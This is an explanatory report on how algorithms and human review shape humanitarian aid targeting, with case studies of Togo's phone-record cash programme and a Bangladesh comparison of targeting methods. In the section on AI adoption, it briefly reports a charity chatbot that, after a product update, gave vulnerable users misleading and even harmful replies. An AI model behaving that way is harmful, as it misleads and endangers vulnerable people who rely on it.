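# Human Review of Algorithmic Recommendations in Humanitarian Aid

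## How algorithms enter aid decisions, and what over-reliance means

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, medical care and protection that governments, United Nations agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent and charities provide to people in wars, disasters and epidemics. There is seldom enough of it, so someone has to choose which places and households receive help. Aid workers call this targeting, and they have long relied on household surveys, simple formulas, village committees and the judgement of field staff to do it. Now a computer model sometimes produces an initial selection, and a staff member reviews it before any aid goes out.

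A final human review is the usual response to the concern that an algorithm will misjudge people's circumstances. How well it works depends on what the reviewer can see and what they have the power to change.

### One decision, from data to delivery

Suppose an agency plans to give cash to poor families in a district where the harvest has failed. It has $300,000 and wants to give each family $100, so it can help 3,000 of the district's 10,000 families. The agency could visit every family to find out who is poor, which is called screening, but it does not have the time or money.

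The agency works from cheaper data, such as phone records, satellite images, or a quick census of roofs, livestock and family size. A model uses the data to give each family a score that estimates how poor it is. The families are then ranked by score, and the budget determines the cut-off. If there is enough money for 3,000 families, the next family on the list gets nothing, even if the gap between its score and the one above it is far smaller than the model's usual error. Staff approve the list, a payment company sends the cash, and families below the cut-off can complain if the agency has set up a way to do so.

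People can intervene in this chain at design, approval, appeal and audit, and they can fix different problems at each stage. During design, they decide what "poor" means, which data to use and whether a large family should count for more than a small one. Design also raises the question of moral representation, which concerns whose values go into the rule and whether the people who will live with it had a say. At the approval stage, an officer can add or remove a name but often knows little about the family beyond its score. In an appeal, the family can supply a fact that the data lacked, but this helps only those who know that the list exists and are willing to contest it.

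After the payments, the agency can audit the decisions by visiting a random sample of families on both sides of the eligibility cutoff and counting the mistakes. This is too late to correct that round of payments, but it can expose a pattern, such as a model regularly missing widows or one remote valley, that an officer reviewing one file at a time would be unlikely to notice. The sample has to be representative. Maria Haas, a data-protection researcher at Maastricht University, warned on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that test data skewed towards more visible groups can hide the gaps a test should find.

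None of these interventions creates more places. An officer who adds a family to the list must drop another or find another $100.

### Exclusion and inclusion errors

In a smaller example, the agency can aid three of ten households, A to J, and only A, C and F are poor. Its formula happens to rank the households alphabetically, so A, B and C receive aid. That makes two mistakes, because B is comfortable and F should have received aid instead.

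Exclusion error is the share of people meeting the need criterion who do not receive aid, here one poor household in three (33%). Inclusion error is the share of recipients who do not meet the criterion, also one in three here. The two rates are equal only because there are exactly as many places as poor households, so each place given to someone like B leaves someone like F without aid.

Changing the budget changes the error rates, even if the formula stays the same. With two places, A and B receive aid, and exclusion error doubles to 67%. With six places, every poor household receives aid, but half the recipients are not poor. A funding cut can therefore add as much error to a recipient list as a bad model can.

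Which number an agency quotes also matters. The formula classified eight of the ten households correctly, so its developers could truthfully call it 80% accurate even though it missed a third of the poor. It still did much better than choosing three households at random, which would miss 70% of the poor on average. A reviewer who swaps B for F reduces both error rates to zero, but one who swaps C for D, perhaps because D's house looked shabby on the day, raises both to 67%.

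### Formulas, learned scores and written summaries

*Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) defines an algorithm for aid workers as a set of rules, or a "recipe", for a computer to follow. This definition covers very different algorithms, which require different work from a reviewer.

The simplest algorithm is a fixed formula. Aid agencies and governments often use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from traits that are easier to observe, such as housing and assets. The formula gives a set number of points for each trait, such as having a tin roof or owning a goat. Anyone with the scoring sheet can recalculate the score, and a family can point out a wrong answer, such as a listed goat that has since died.

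In machine learning, developers give the computer examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The examples might be a few thousand households whose consumption a survey has already measured, and the computer finds patterns in them that it then applies to everyone else. The line between this and a fixed formula is blurry, since statisticians commonly estimate the weights of a proxy means test from survey data too. For a reviewer, the practical difference is whether a person can follow the calculation. An officer can't recompute a score built from hundreds of features of someone's phone use, so the only real check is evidence from outside the model. Such a model can also become outdated. Haas notes that a model trained once on a fixed dataset locks in the patterns of that moment, and old patterns stop holding in a crisis.

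A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text. An analyst might give it two hundred field reports and ask for a page on which districts are worst off. If a manager uses that page to decide where to send aid, it shapes the allocation even if it contains no score or formal cut-off. Omissions from the page are harder to detect than invented statements. A reviewer can check a statement by looking for its source, but to discover that the summary left out a village, someone has to read the field reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

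### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's recommendation when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Who is at fault therefore depends on what evidence the person had. Suppose an officer approves a list that leaves household F without aid. If the officer has only the ranking and the roof-and-livestock data used to produce it, the fault lies in the design, and the officer has not over-relied on the ranking. If the file also holds a field worker's note that F's only earner died last month, approving the list anyway is over-reliance.

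One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence warrants. Lack of time can also cause it. An officer with one afternoon to review 3,000 names may approve them all, even while believing the model is bad. Haas describes over-reliance across an organisation, where staff treat flawed inputs as complete and trust the outputs "without critical scrutiny".

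An override is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. It can be right or wrong, and counting overrides does not show which. A reviewer who never overrides may not be paying attention, or the algorithm may be very good.

The phrase agencies use most readily is "human in the loop". It means that a person must approve, or can change, an output before it takes effect, but it doesn't specify how much that person does. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Armin Wedler, an engineer at the German Aerospace Centre, used the phrase about a truck for the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. A driver in a safe control room would steer the truck remotely through the most dangerous stretch of its route. The phrase applies both to this driver, who does the job, and to an officer who clicks "approve" 3,000 times.

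Continuous human review is a broader idea, in which people check a system's design, individual decisions, appeals and overall errors before, during and after its use. It also costs more, and reviewers can be as mistaken or biased as anyone else.

### The principles behind the list

Aid organisations hold themselves to four principles, which give a targeting error its moral weight:

- Humanity: relieve suffering wherever it is found, and respect the dignity of the people who suffer.
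- Impartiality: give aid according to need alone.
- Neutrality: do not take sides in a conflict.
- Independence: keep decisions about aid free of the political, economic and military aims of others.

Targeting most directly affects impartiality. Haas is concerned that training data often over-represents groups that are more digitally visible or that donors have funded well in the past, so a model works better for them than for others who may need help just as much. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Neutrality and independence come under strain when an agency depends for its data on governments or companies that have their own purposes.

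### Why the pressure to automate has grown

Money is the main reason. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, put humanitarian aid from its donor members at $15.5 billion in 2025, down 35.8% in a year after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. Aid of all kinds fell by 23.1%, the largest annual drop on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of that drop. These figures come from the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), with final ones planned for December 2026. The OECD expected total aid to shrink by another 5.8% in 2026. By November the projected fall was 6.9%, according to Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*.

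The UN's plans already work like a ranking with cut-offs. Its humanitarian office, OCHA, coordinates a yearly appeal. *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (OCHA, 2025) put the number of people in need at 239 million. The plan was to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, or a priority group of 87 million for $23 billion if the full sum did not arrive. By the UN's count, aid reached 95 million people in 2026, while 31 million with severe needs received none.

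The UN's humanitarian overview for 2027 came out on 7 December 2026. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reported that the UN and its partners want $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) put the number who need help at about 234 million, so the plan would leave out 86 million people even if donors funded it in full.

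It is unclear how far donors fell short in 2026 because news reports give different figures. Hürriyet Daily News, carrying an AFP story, reported that the 2026 appeal was 45% funded. Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026), carrying a Reuters story the same day, put the figure at about 71%. AFP may have measured against the full $33 billion appeal and Reuters against the $23 billion priority part. Both percentages would then amount to roughly $15 or $16 billion, but neither agency said which total it used.

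When agencies have less money and fewer staff, a tool that ranks households quickly and cheaply is hard to turn down. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes AI as "the technology of humanitarian austerity". The same cuts threaten the data such tools need. Heilprin (2026) reported in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* that needs assessments and monitoring systems are at risk. The damage measured so far is modest. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* estimated that 68% of crisis data across 22 operations was available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. But a model can still produce a score from old data, and the officer who has to approve that score will see nothing to distinguish it from one based on new data.

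### How widely agencies use AI, and the argument over it

Most aid workers now use AI, though mainly for office work. The best recent figures come from a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, described in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's briefing note *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026). According to the academy's announcement, *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly*, three quarters of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than one in ten worked in an organisation that had integrated it widely. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative also cites findings that 95% used AI tools at all and less than a quarter had a formal AI policy at work. People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so these shares may be too high.

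They also contain little information about targeting. A manager at the academy told Devex, in *The AI skills global development professionals need in 2026*, that staff use AI mostly to review documents, translate and keep daily operations going. Fewer uses are close to allocation. Geo News described one, Disha, a UN initiative with partners including Google. It analyses anonymised phone data to spot where people flee in a disaster and satellite images to estimate building damage. Its output can determine which town relief teams go to first.

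The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, makes the case for AI but also has a stake in it. *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports 20 projects. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, the IRC's research chief, Annan (2026), argues that aid organisations should be among AI's strongest advocates as well as its biggest sceptics, because needs are rising while donors are pulling back, and AI can find people whom existing records miss. One planned pilot in Somalia would use satellite images to look for children absent from the census so that vaccinators can reach them. Annan hopes it will reach 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by up to a quarter, though these figures are forecasts.

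Annan's best evidence is a six-month test of an AI assistant by Signpost, the IRC's information service, in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers scored the assistant's answers for safety and for sensitivity to the client and to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because nearly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. This was a careful way to introduce the tool, but its safety now depends on how many failing answers the moderators catch while working at the new speed, which the model's pass rate does not measure.

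Sceptics doubt that most AI is adopted so carefully. *Buyer beware*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, draws on more than 70 interviews across the aid sector and beyond. It describes AI coming in "mostly by the backdoor", as staff try chatbots on their own and technology companies add AI features to software that agencies already use. In one case, a product update switched on unexpected features in an American charity's chatbot, which then gave vulnerable users misleading and even harmful replies. Because nobody decides to adopt such tools, no approval stage guards against them. The survey results are consistent with this account, though using AI to translate an email without a policy is very different from using a model to decide who receives food.

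No amount of testing would answer another objection. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, accepts that AI can make delivery more efficient but holds that no one can code it to make moral choices. This is partly right, but people make the moral choice when they decide what counts as need and where to cut off the list of recipients, whether a computer or a committee then does the sorting. The danger is that an officer will mistake the resulting number for a measurement and defer to somebody else's value judgement without realising it.

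Haas, who is not enthusiastic about AI, adds that people are not inherently better than machines at identifying needs, and that many systems without AI also suffer from limited data and human error. A fair test of a model therefore compares it with whatever the agency would otherwise use. If the village committee would also have missed household F, removing the formula would not help that household.

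## Togo: choosing cash recipients from phone records

When COVID-19 reached the West African country of Togo in March 2020, the government had little data on which of its 8 million people were poor. It had no register of household incomes, and the last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. Officials chose rural cash recipients by how they used their phones. Researchers then measured how many poor people this method missed, and how many the government's other options would have missed.

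The programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), began in April 2020 without machine learning. It paid informal workers, such as hairdressers, tailors and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé, where lockdown had stopped many from working. Officials took people's occupations and home areas from the voter roll, which covered about 87% of adults. According to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021), a small team built the platform in ten days. People applied by dialling a short code, which opened a text menu that works on even the most basic phones. The money went to a mobile money account linked to a phone number.

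Poverty in Togo is worst in the countryside. When GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, agreed to fund a rural expansion, the government aimed to reach the poorest areas and the poorest people within them. The budget would cover about 29% of the people who registered there.

### From satellite images to a list of phone numbers

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, who designed the method and later evaluated it themselves, describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They started with wealth estimates for every 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square, which an earlier model had produced from satellite images. They averaged the estimates within each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, weighting each square by its population. They ranked the 397 cantons, and the programme selected the poorest 100. Across cantons, the estimates had a correlation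 of 0.57 with consumption measured by a household survey (1 would be a perfect match), so the ranking probably put some cantons on the wrong side of the cutoff. The researchers discussed the model's calibration at this stage with officials who knew local conditions, according to *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the government and the World Bank.

To rank people within the cantons, the team needed examples of poor and less poor phone users. In September 2020 interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers and completed 8,915 usable interviews. Measuring a household's consumption takes hours of questions about more than 200 items, which is too long for a phone call, so the interviewers asked about traits such as assets, education and children. The team then used 12 of these traits in a proxy means test to estimate each person's consumption.

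With the respondents' consent, the researchers matched these estimates to records from Togo's two phone companies. The records show who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, along with data use and mobile money payments, but not what was said or written. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study from rural Togo, notes that the companies also log the balances of both parties to a mobile money transfer. The team reduced each person's records to roughly a thousand numbers, such as how many contacts the person had or how often they called at night.

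A computer then searched for combinations of those numbers associated with poverty. It used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The model estimated daily consumption for all 5.83 million subscribers in the country. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test. Estimates based only on the locations of people's calls had a correlation of 0.35, so a large part of a person's score came from where they used their phone.

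The cut-off was $1.25 a day. About 750,000 phone numbers nationwide fell below it, and the researchers sent the ministry only a list of those numbers. Lawson and colleagues present this as a privacy safeguard, and it was sensible because call records can reveal a great deal about a person's life. But it also left the ministry's staff with nothing to review. An official who wondered why someone was missing from the list could not see that person's score or what had produced it.

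Subscribers also had little say in how their data was used. Applicants agreed to share their data when they registered, but the model had scored everyone on the network, including people who never applied. Lawson and colleagues suggest that future programmes consider letting people opt in or out.

### Enrolment checks and complaints

The rural programme opened in November 2020. An applicant dialled the code and typed in a voter number, a surname and a security code printed on the voter card. The system then made three automatic checks:

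- whether the voter number and security code matched the voter roll;
- whether the applicant's registered home was in one of the chosen cantons;
- whether the phone number was on the researchers' list.

The system enrolled everyone who passed, without any official approving individual names, and sent the first payment within minutes.

People who failed received no notice, because the programme might still include them later if, for example, it added their canton. Those who wondered what had happened typically called a free hotline, where an operator explained that they could still be considered. This is a weak form of appeal, because applicants had no refusal or stated reason to contest, and Lawson and colleagues describe no procedure for correcting a score.

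The hotline did help to fix a different problem. Some polling stations still had voter rolls on display after the February 2020 presidential election, and the rolls showed voter numbers, so anyone could copy a stranger's number and apply with it. After callers reported fraudulent attempts, the ministry began asking for the security code, which appears only on the voter card, and this change also protected people who had never called.

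An outside auditor also compared the payment records with the eligibility rules every day and checked that the money had arrived. These checks could catch a missing payment or a payment to somebody off the list, but not a payment to a financially comfortable trader whom the model had scored as poor, because that payment followed the programme's rules. GiveDirectly phoned recipients and other community members throughout to look for problems, which at least brought in evidence from outside the system.

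### How many poor people the model found

Aiken and colleagues tested the model on the people in the September survey, counting the poorest 29% as poor because the budget could cover that share. The model's exclusion error was 53%, compared with 59% to 78% for the other methods Togo could have used.

Suppose 1,000 phone users live in these cantons, 290 of them are poor, and there are 290 places. The model gives 136 places to poor people and 154 to people who are better off, so 154 poor people get nothing. Its accuracy is still 69%, compared with 59% for a lottery, because accuracy also counts the 556 people who are not poor and are correctly left out.

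The table converts the team's results into numbers of people. The nationwide column comes from a simulation based on a 2018–2019 household survey that measured consumption directly.

| Method | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Poor people reached, of 290 | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 136 | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 119 | 48% |
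| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 113 | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 96 | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 93 | 60% |
| Lottery | 70% | 87 | 71% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 64 | 76% |
| Proxy means test, impossible in Togo in 2020 | not tested | not tested | 37% |

The original rule does worse than a lottery in the countryside, where it would have directed money away from farmers. It suited its first purpose of helping city workers who had lost their income.

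GiveDirectly described the gain over geographic targeting as 4,000 to 8,000 more people receiving aid. Since the budget fixed the number of places, the model changed how many of the recipients were poor. The range is about what an improvement of 8 to 14 percentage points would produce across the 57,000 or so places in the first phase.

In the nationwide simulation, the proxy means test reached 183 of every 290 poor people, against 145 for the phone model. Togo could not use the test because it would have required surveying every household during the pandemic. The test's 37% miss rate is also optimistic, because the team built and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a later paper by the same group (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues), compared phone scores with surveys and community choice in Bangladesh.

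### Errors that a check of the scores would miss

If the ministry had given an officer the full ranking and a week to review it, the officer could have spotted a few odd scores, but several of the largest sources of error would not have been visible in the ranking.

People without phones had no score. In the 2018–2019 survey, half of rural adults and only a third of rural women owned a phone. Households that gave interviewers no phone number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Aiken and colleagues left people with no access to a phone out of the comparison because any method that paid through mobile money would have missed them. The 53% therefore describes errors among phone users only. Applicants could borrow a phone, but each needed their own SIM card, and buying a new one did not get them a score. The model could not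 score about 27% of registered SIM cards because they had no outgoing calls or texts in the months it covered. People may have bought these cards in order to apply.

Many others were never assessed by the model. Aiken and colleagues estimate that only about 35 to 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model found 61% of the poor people who registered, a higher share than it found among poor phone users generally. Multiplying these shares suggests that only about 15 to 18 of every 100 poor voters in the chosen cantons received money. This figure is rough because the shares come from different datasets, but it means that registering more poor people would have helped more than improving the algorithm, provided there was money to pay them.

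The evaluation judged who was poor using a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption. The formula captured about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country. A version built for rural areas alone captured only 17%, because rural households differ less in the traits it uses. If the formula and the phone model both wrongly classed a poor person as comfortable, the evaluation would count that as a success. Most comparisons between the methods changed little under the rural formula, so their ranking seems fairly reliable. The 53% figure is less reliable, because in the nationwide simulation every method looked more accurate against the formula than against measured consumption.

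The formula also relied on things that change slowly. Lawson and colleagues point out that a family hit by the pandemic might eat less while keeping its radio and motorcycle. The formula's result would stay the same, and training a model to imitate the formula would do little to help it detect the family's hardship.

The model becomes less accurate as it and its phone data age. Togo ran its survey just before the expansion, which is the best case for accuracy. When the team tested a model and phone data that were about 18 months old, precision, the share of recipients who are actually poor, fell by 10 to 14%. In the example with 290 places, the program would reach about 15 to 20 fewer poor people, losing nearly all of the model's advantage over choosing the poorest districts. This happens partly because people change numbers. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the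 network in 2019.

The researchers checked for bias and found no sign that the model systematically missed women, particular ethnic or religious groups, or people of certain ages. Geographic targeting produced the largest imbalances. This is reassuring about the model, but the check covered only heads of households with active phones, so it does not show whether the programme as a whole was fair to the two thirds of rural women who had no phone of their own.

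### Whether Togo made the right choice

The model performed better than the methods the government was considering, but it missed half the poor. Which of these results matters more depends on the decision being made.

Togo's government had to act within weeks and avoid face-to-face contact, so it is right to compare the model with the alternatives that were available. The model's mistakes were also less serious than they sound. By the formula's estimate, 76% of people in the survey lived below the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day. Even if the 154 places that went to people outside the poorest 29% had been given out at random within that group, about 100 would have gone to people below that line.

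Aiken and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving more weight to money that reached poorer people. Under their formula, an extra dollar for someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as for someone living on $2. By this measure the phone model again came first in the rural programme, but in the nationwide simulation it did about as well as choosing the poorest areas. The weighting is a moral choice, and someone who cared less about the gap between poor and very poor would see a smaller benefit from targeting of any kind.

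The best argument against the phone model is the simpler rule in the second row of the table, which puts farm workers first. It would have reached 119 poor people instead of the model's 136, but it did slightly better than the model in the nationwide simulation. Anyone can understand the rule, and a farmer whom the voter roll lists as a tailor can point out the error. Lawson and colleagues say the government moved away from occupations because rural ones varied too little. That is a real drawback, because 41% of people in the rural survey were farm workers and the programme would have had to draw lots among them. If the rule became permanent, many people with other occupations would presumably register as farmers to qualify.

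Seventeen more poor people in every 290 is a good reason to use the model in an emergency, but a much weaker reason to keep using it once there is time to visit households and hear appeals. The researchers recommend using phone scores to supplement traditional methods in crises or where other data are missing or out of date. Togo seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Lawson and colleagues describe plans for a national identity system and a household register, and Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* reports that the government is expanding its safety net with $100 million from the World Bank.

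### Why phone data could not show whether the money helped

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) used a randomised trial within Novissi to test whether a model that estimates poverty from phone records can also measure the effects of cash payments. If it can, a government could judge whether the programme is working by checking whether recipients' scores improve, without paying for another survey.

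The trial covered 49,083 people who had registered and passed all the checks, and who were randomly assigned to two groups. The first group, of 27,673 people, received five monthly payments of $13 to $15.50 straight away. The second group, of 21,410, received the same total from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that it was coming. In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers surveyed 9,511 people from both groups.

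The surveys showed that the small payments had helped a little. Food security rose by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072, each enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 53rd percentile. People also rated their economic position slightly higher, though the evidence for that was weaker.

Nearly all of this was missing from the phone-based estimates. A model trained before the payments estimated practically no effect on food security, and recipients appeared very slightly poorer than the comparison group. Retraining on the May survey did not help much. The new model showed a faint improvement in mental health, along with one in access to health care that the survey had not found. A donor relying on these estimates could reasonably have concluded that Novissi was failing.

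The researchers also tested whether a model could use phone records to tell people who had been paid from people who had not. Given one of each, it identified the paid person about 52% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they added mobile money transactions, it was right 99.8% of the time, because the payments themselves were in the data. The method could therefore detect the payments, but $15 a month had hardly changed how people used their phones.

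The researchers offer several explanations. Everyone in the trial was rural and had a low score, so there was little variation to detect. Phone use may also reflect lasting wealth more closely than short-term hardship. Geography probably matters as well, because poverty differs a lot between cantons, which call locations can pick up, while hunger and distress vary mostly among neighbours. The model had also begun to go out of date within nine months. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, mentions a 2026 study of four countries in which phone data also predicted stable poverty better than food security or mental health. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2026) repeat the original conclusion in the latest version of the trial paper.

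The failure could be specific to small payments, and J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* suggests that larger grants might leave clearer traces. But even with larger grants, it would still be a problem to check a selection with the data that produced it. If a poor woman's call records make her look comfortable, the model leaves her out in November. The same kind of records will probably make her look comfortable again in May, so monitoring would appear to support the decision to exclude her.

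The trial's surveys do not solve this either, because everyone in them had already passed the model's cut-off. The trial shows that cash helped these people, but it cannot support J-PAL's view that their gains in well-being are a sign that the programme effectively reached vulnerable households. Finding the people the model rejected would have required visits to households on both sides of the cut-off, including households without a phone. The researchers had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but a new wave of COVID-19 forced them to postpone it indefinitely.

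## Bangladesh: phone scores compared with household surveys and community choice

The Togo evaluation did not include selection by local people, so it could not test the common objection to computer scoring that neighbours already know who is poor. Two of the Togo researchers and three new colleagues tested this in southern Bangladesh in 2023. Residents' meetings identified about a quarter of the poorest households, a phone model about a third, and a formula based on household visits about half. How much this counts against local knowledge depends on how the researchers defined "poor".

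### Three ways of choosing in the same villages

The study took place in Cox's Bazar, a district that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. GiveDirectly and the government wanted to give about $300 to each of the poorest 21% of households in the surrounding communities. Aiken and colleagues first listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and recorded their phone numbers. They then asked 5,006 randomly chosen households in 180 neighbourhoods detailed questions about what they consumed. They used consumption per person as the standard for judging every method.

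The researchers compared three main ways of ranking the surveyed households:

- Phone scoring worked much as it had in Togo, except that people consented before the phone companies processed their records.
- The proxy means test used 45 traits, such as family size, roof material and whether the household owned a fridge.
- Community-based targeting, in which local people choose the recipients themselves, relied on meetings of 12 to 25 residents from all walks of life. They placed a card for each household along a string, in order from poorest to best off.

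The $300 transfers went to the 22,000 households that the phone model scored as poorest. GiveDirectly reports a payment of 15,000 taka, half the amount in the paper. Community members decided at the meetings who received a payment of about $9. No payments depended on the proxy means test, which the researchers only simulated from the survey.

The table applies the results to 1,000 households, of which 210 are poor, with 210 places available.

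| Method | Exclusion error | Poor households reached, of 210 | Cost per extra household screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 109 | $1.25 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 58% | 88 | not estimated |
| Phone records with machine learning | 68% | 67 | about zero |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 69% | 65 | not estimated |
| Community meeting | 74% | 55 | $2.33 |
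| Poorest local areas | 76% | 50 | not estimated |
| Lottery | 79% | 44 | not estimated |

The proxy means test did best because a visitor can record things that directly affect consumption per person, above all how many people share the household's income. Phone use is a much weaker signal of consumption. The most informative phone feature, the average amount of credit people added to their phones, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption. Households in Cox's Bazar, a small area, also differ less than households across a whole country, which makes them harder to rank by any method.

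As in Togo, the test's result is a best case. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that many real programmes use cruder formulas.

The meetings faced a harder test than the other methods. Residents ranked only their own neighbourhood, and the researchers treated the bottom fifth of each neighbourhood as equally poor. When the researchers looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, the phone model found 28% of them and the meetings found 26%, so most of the phone model's lead disappeared. The meetings also took place in November, eight months after the consumption survey. If a family's earner fell ill that summer and the neighbours ranked the family as poorer because of it, the researchers could have counted this as a mistake.

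Even so, the neighbours' knowledge seems to have been limited. In the household survey, people privately rated eight randomly chosen neighbours and themselves. Without the self-ratings, this method found only 28% of the poor, perhaps because people don't know how much their neighbours spend.

### Money for screening and money for families

The money an agency spends on finding poor people reduces the amount it can give them. If the budget is B, screening costs C and there are n recipients, each receives (B − C) / n. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems (2026)*, which extends the Bangladesh analysis, points out that earlier research seldom weighed better screening against larger transfers.

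Aiken and colleagues calculated the costs of screening for a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. The proxy means test would cost $177,900, leaving $229 per recipient. Phone scoring would cost $46,600, leaving $236. By the same arithmetic, community meetings would leave about $226. Choosing the proxy means test over phone scoring would therefore give each family $7 less, but about 4,200 more of the 21,000 payments would go to poor households.

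The researchers judged whether that is worth it by valuing a household's consumption c at c^(1−σ) / (1−σ), with σ = 3. This gives poorer households the same extra weight as in the Togo evaluation. They added up the values for all households and compared each method's gain with the gain from perfect, free targeting. The proxy means test achieved 58.5% of that gain, phone scoring 45.1%, community meetings 38.8% and a lottery 32.6%.

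The answer changes when the same money has to cover more people. Suppose a programme pays one household in five and, for simplicity, ignore the fixed costs. Each recipient would get:

| Budget per household screened | With phone scores | With visits at $1.25 | With visits at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | $244 | $230 |
| $5 | $25 | $19 | $5 |

Visiting a household to improve accuracy costs a median of $4 in published research, which is a small share of a budget of $50 per household but most of a budget of $5. Single government cash programmes in Bangladesh typically have between $0.73 and $7.59 for each of the country's 41 million households. At the lower end, visiting every household would cost more than the programme's entire budget, even at $1.25 per visit.

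Using the Bangladesh data, the researchers found that phone scoring was the better choice for budgets below about $4 per household screened if a visit cost $1.25, and below $15 if it cost $4. With the Togo data, the thresholds rose to $31 and $51 because the phone model there was closer in accuracy to the proxy means test. Of 95 countries, 66 had cash assistance budgets large enough to favour the proxy means test under both sets of assumptions at $4 a visit. Ten had budgets small enough to favour phone scoring under both, and the other 19 fell in between.

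For the Togo programme, phone scoring did slightly better than the proxy means test, achieving 68.1% of the possible gain against 65.7%. For this calculation, the paper gives the cost of a visit in Togo as $4, but its total of $311,650 for screening 207,000 households matches a cost of $1.25. At $4, the proxy means test would leave about $69 per recipient instead of the published $78, which would strengthen the case for phones. However, the Togo data leave out households without a matched phone number, which biases the comparison in favour of the phone model.

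The "about zero" in the first table may understate the cost of phone scoring. The $46,600 figure is exactly the cost of the survey that trained the model, so it appears to exclude the researchers' time, and the phone companies provided their data free. The phone numbers came from a door-to-door census. An agency that has to visit every household to collect numbers and consent could ask the scorecard's ten questions during the same visit, as the Bangladesh census did with eight of them. The scorecard also found more poor households than the phone model did.

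Including other omitted factors would make phone scores look better. Counting the time people spend answering questions would raise the cost of the proxy means test by about 9%, and the cost of a meeting by 94% for the households that attend. Agencies can spread the cost of a survey by reusing it for several years, but Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that the proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age.

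### When neighbours mean something else by "poor"

At the meetings in Bangladesh, organisers asked residents who had the lowest "socio-economic status", rather than who consumed the least, but the researchers assessed their answers against household consumption. Residents were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers, even after the researchers allowed for consumption and other differences. A widow with no earning relatives may spend as much this month as a neighbouring family and still have far worse prospects.

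An experiment in Indonesia gives the best evidence for this explanation. The country's national cash programme missed an estimated 47% of the poor in 2005–2006, and protests over the recipient lists became so serious that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), a study conducted with the government, compared methods in 640 neighbourhoods, each randomly assigned a proxy means test, a community meeting or a combination of the two. Each recipient got about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

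When poverty was measured by consumption, the meetings misclassified three percentage points more households than the proxy means test, an increase of about a tenth. They did at least as well at finding the very poorest. They also led to 60% fewer complaints, and residents wanted fewer changes to the list. Meetings cost $65 per village and the proxy means test cost $146, whereas in Bangladesh meetings cost more than the test.

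The residents' rankings helped predict a household's consumption even after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula, so the residents had useful information that it lacked. But they gave more weight to a family's ability to earn, so they considered widowed households poorer than those households' spending implied. Their rankings also matched people's views of their own poverty much better than the formula did.

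This last result did not hold in Bangladesh. When Aiken and colleagues used people's own sense of their wealth as the standard, the rank correlation was 0.20 for the meetings, 0.23 for the phone model and 0.44 for the proxy means test. A different idea of poverty therefore explains only part of why the meetings did poorly there. The smaller attendance is unlikely to explain it, since Indonesian meetings limited to seven invited leaders did as well as open ones.

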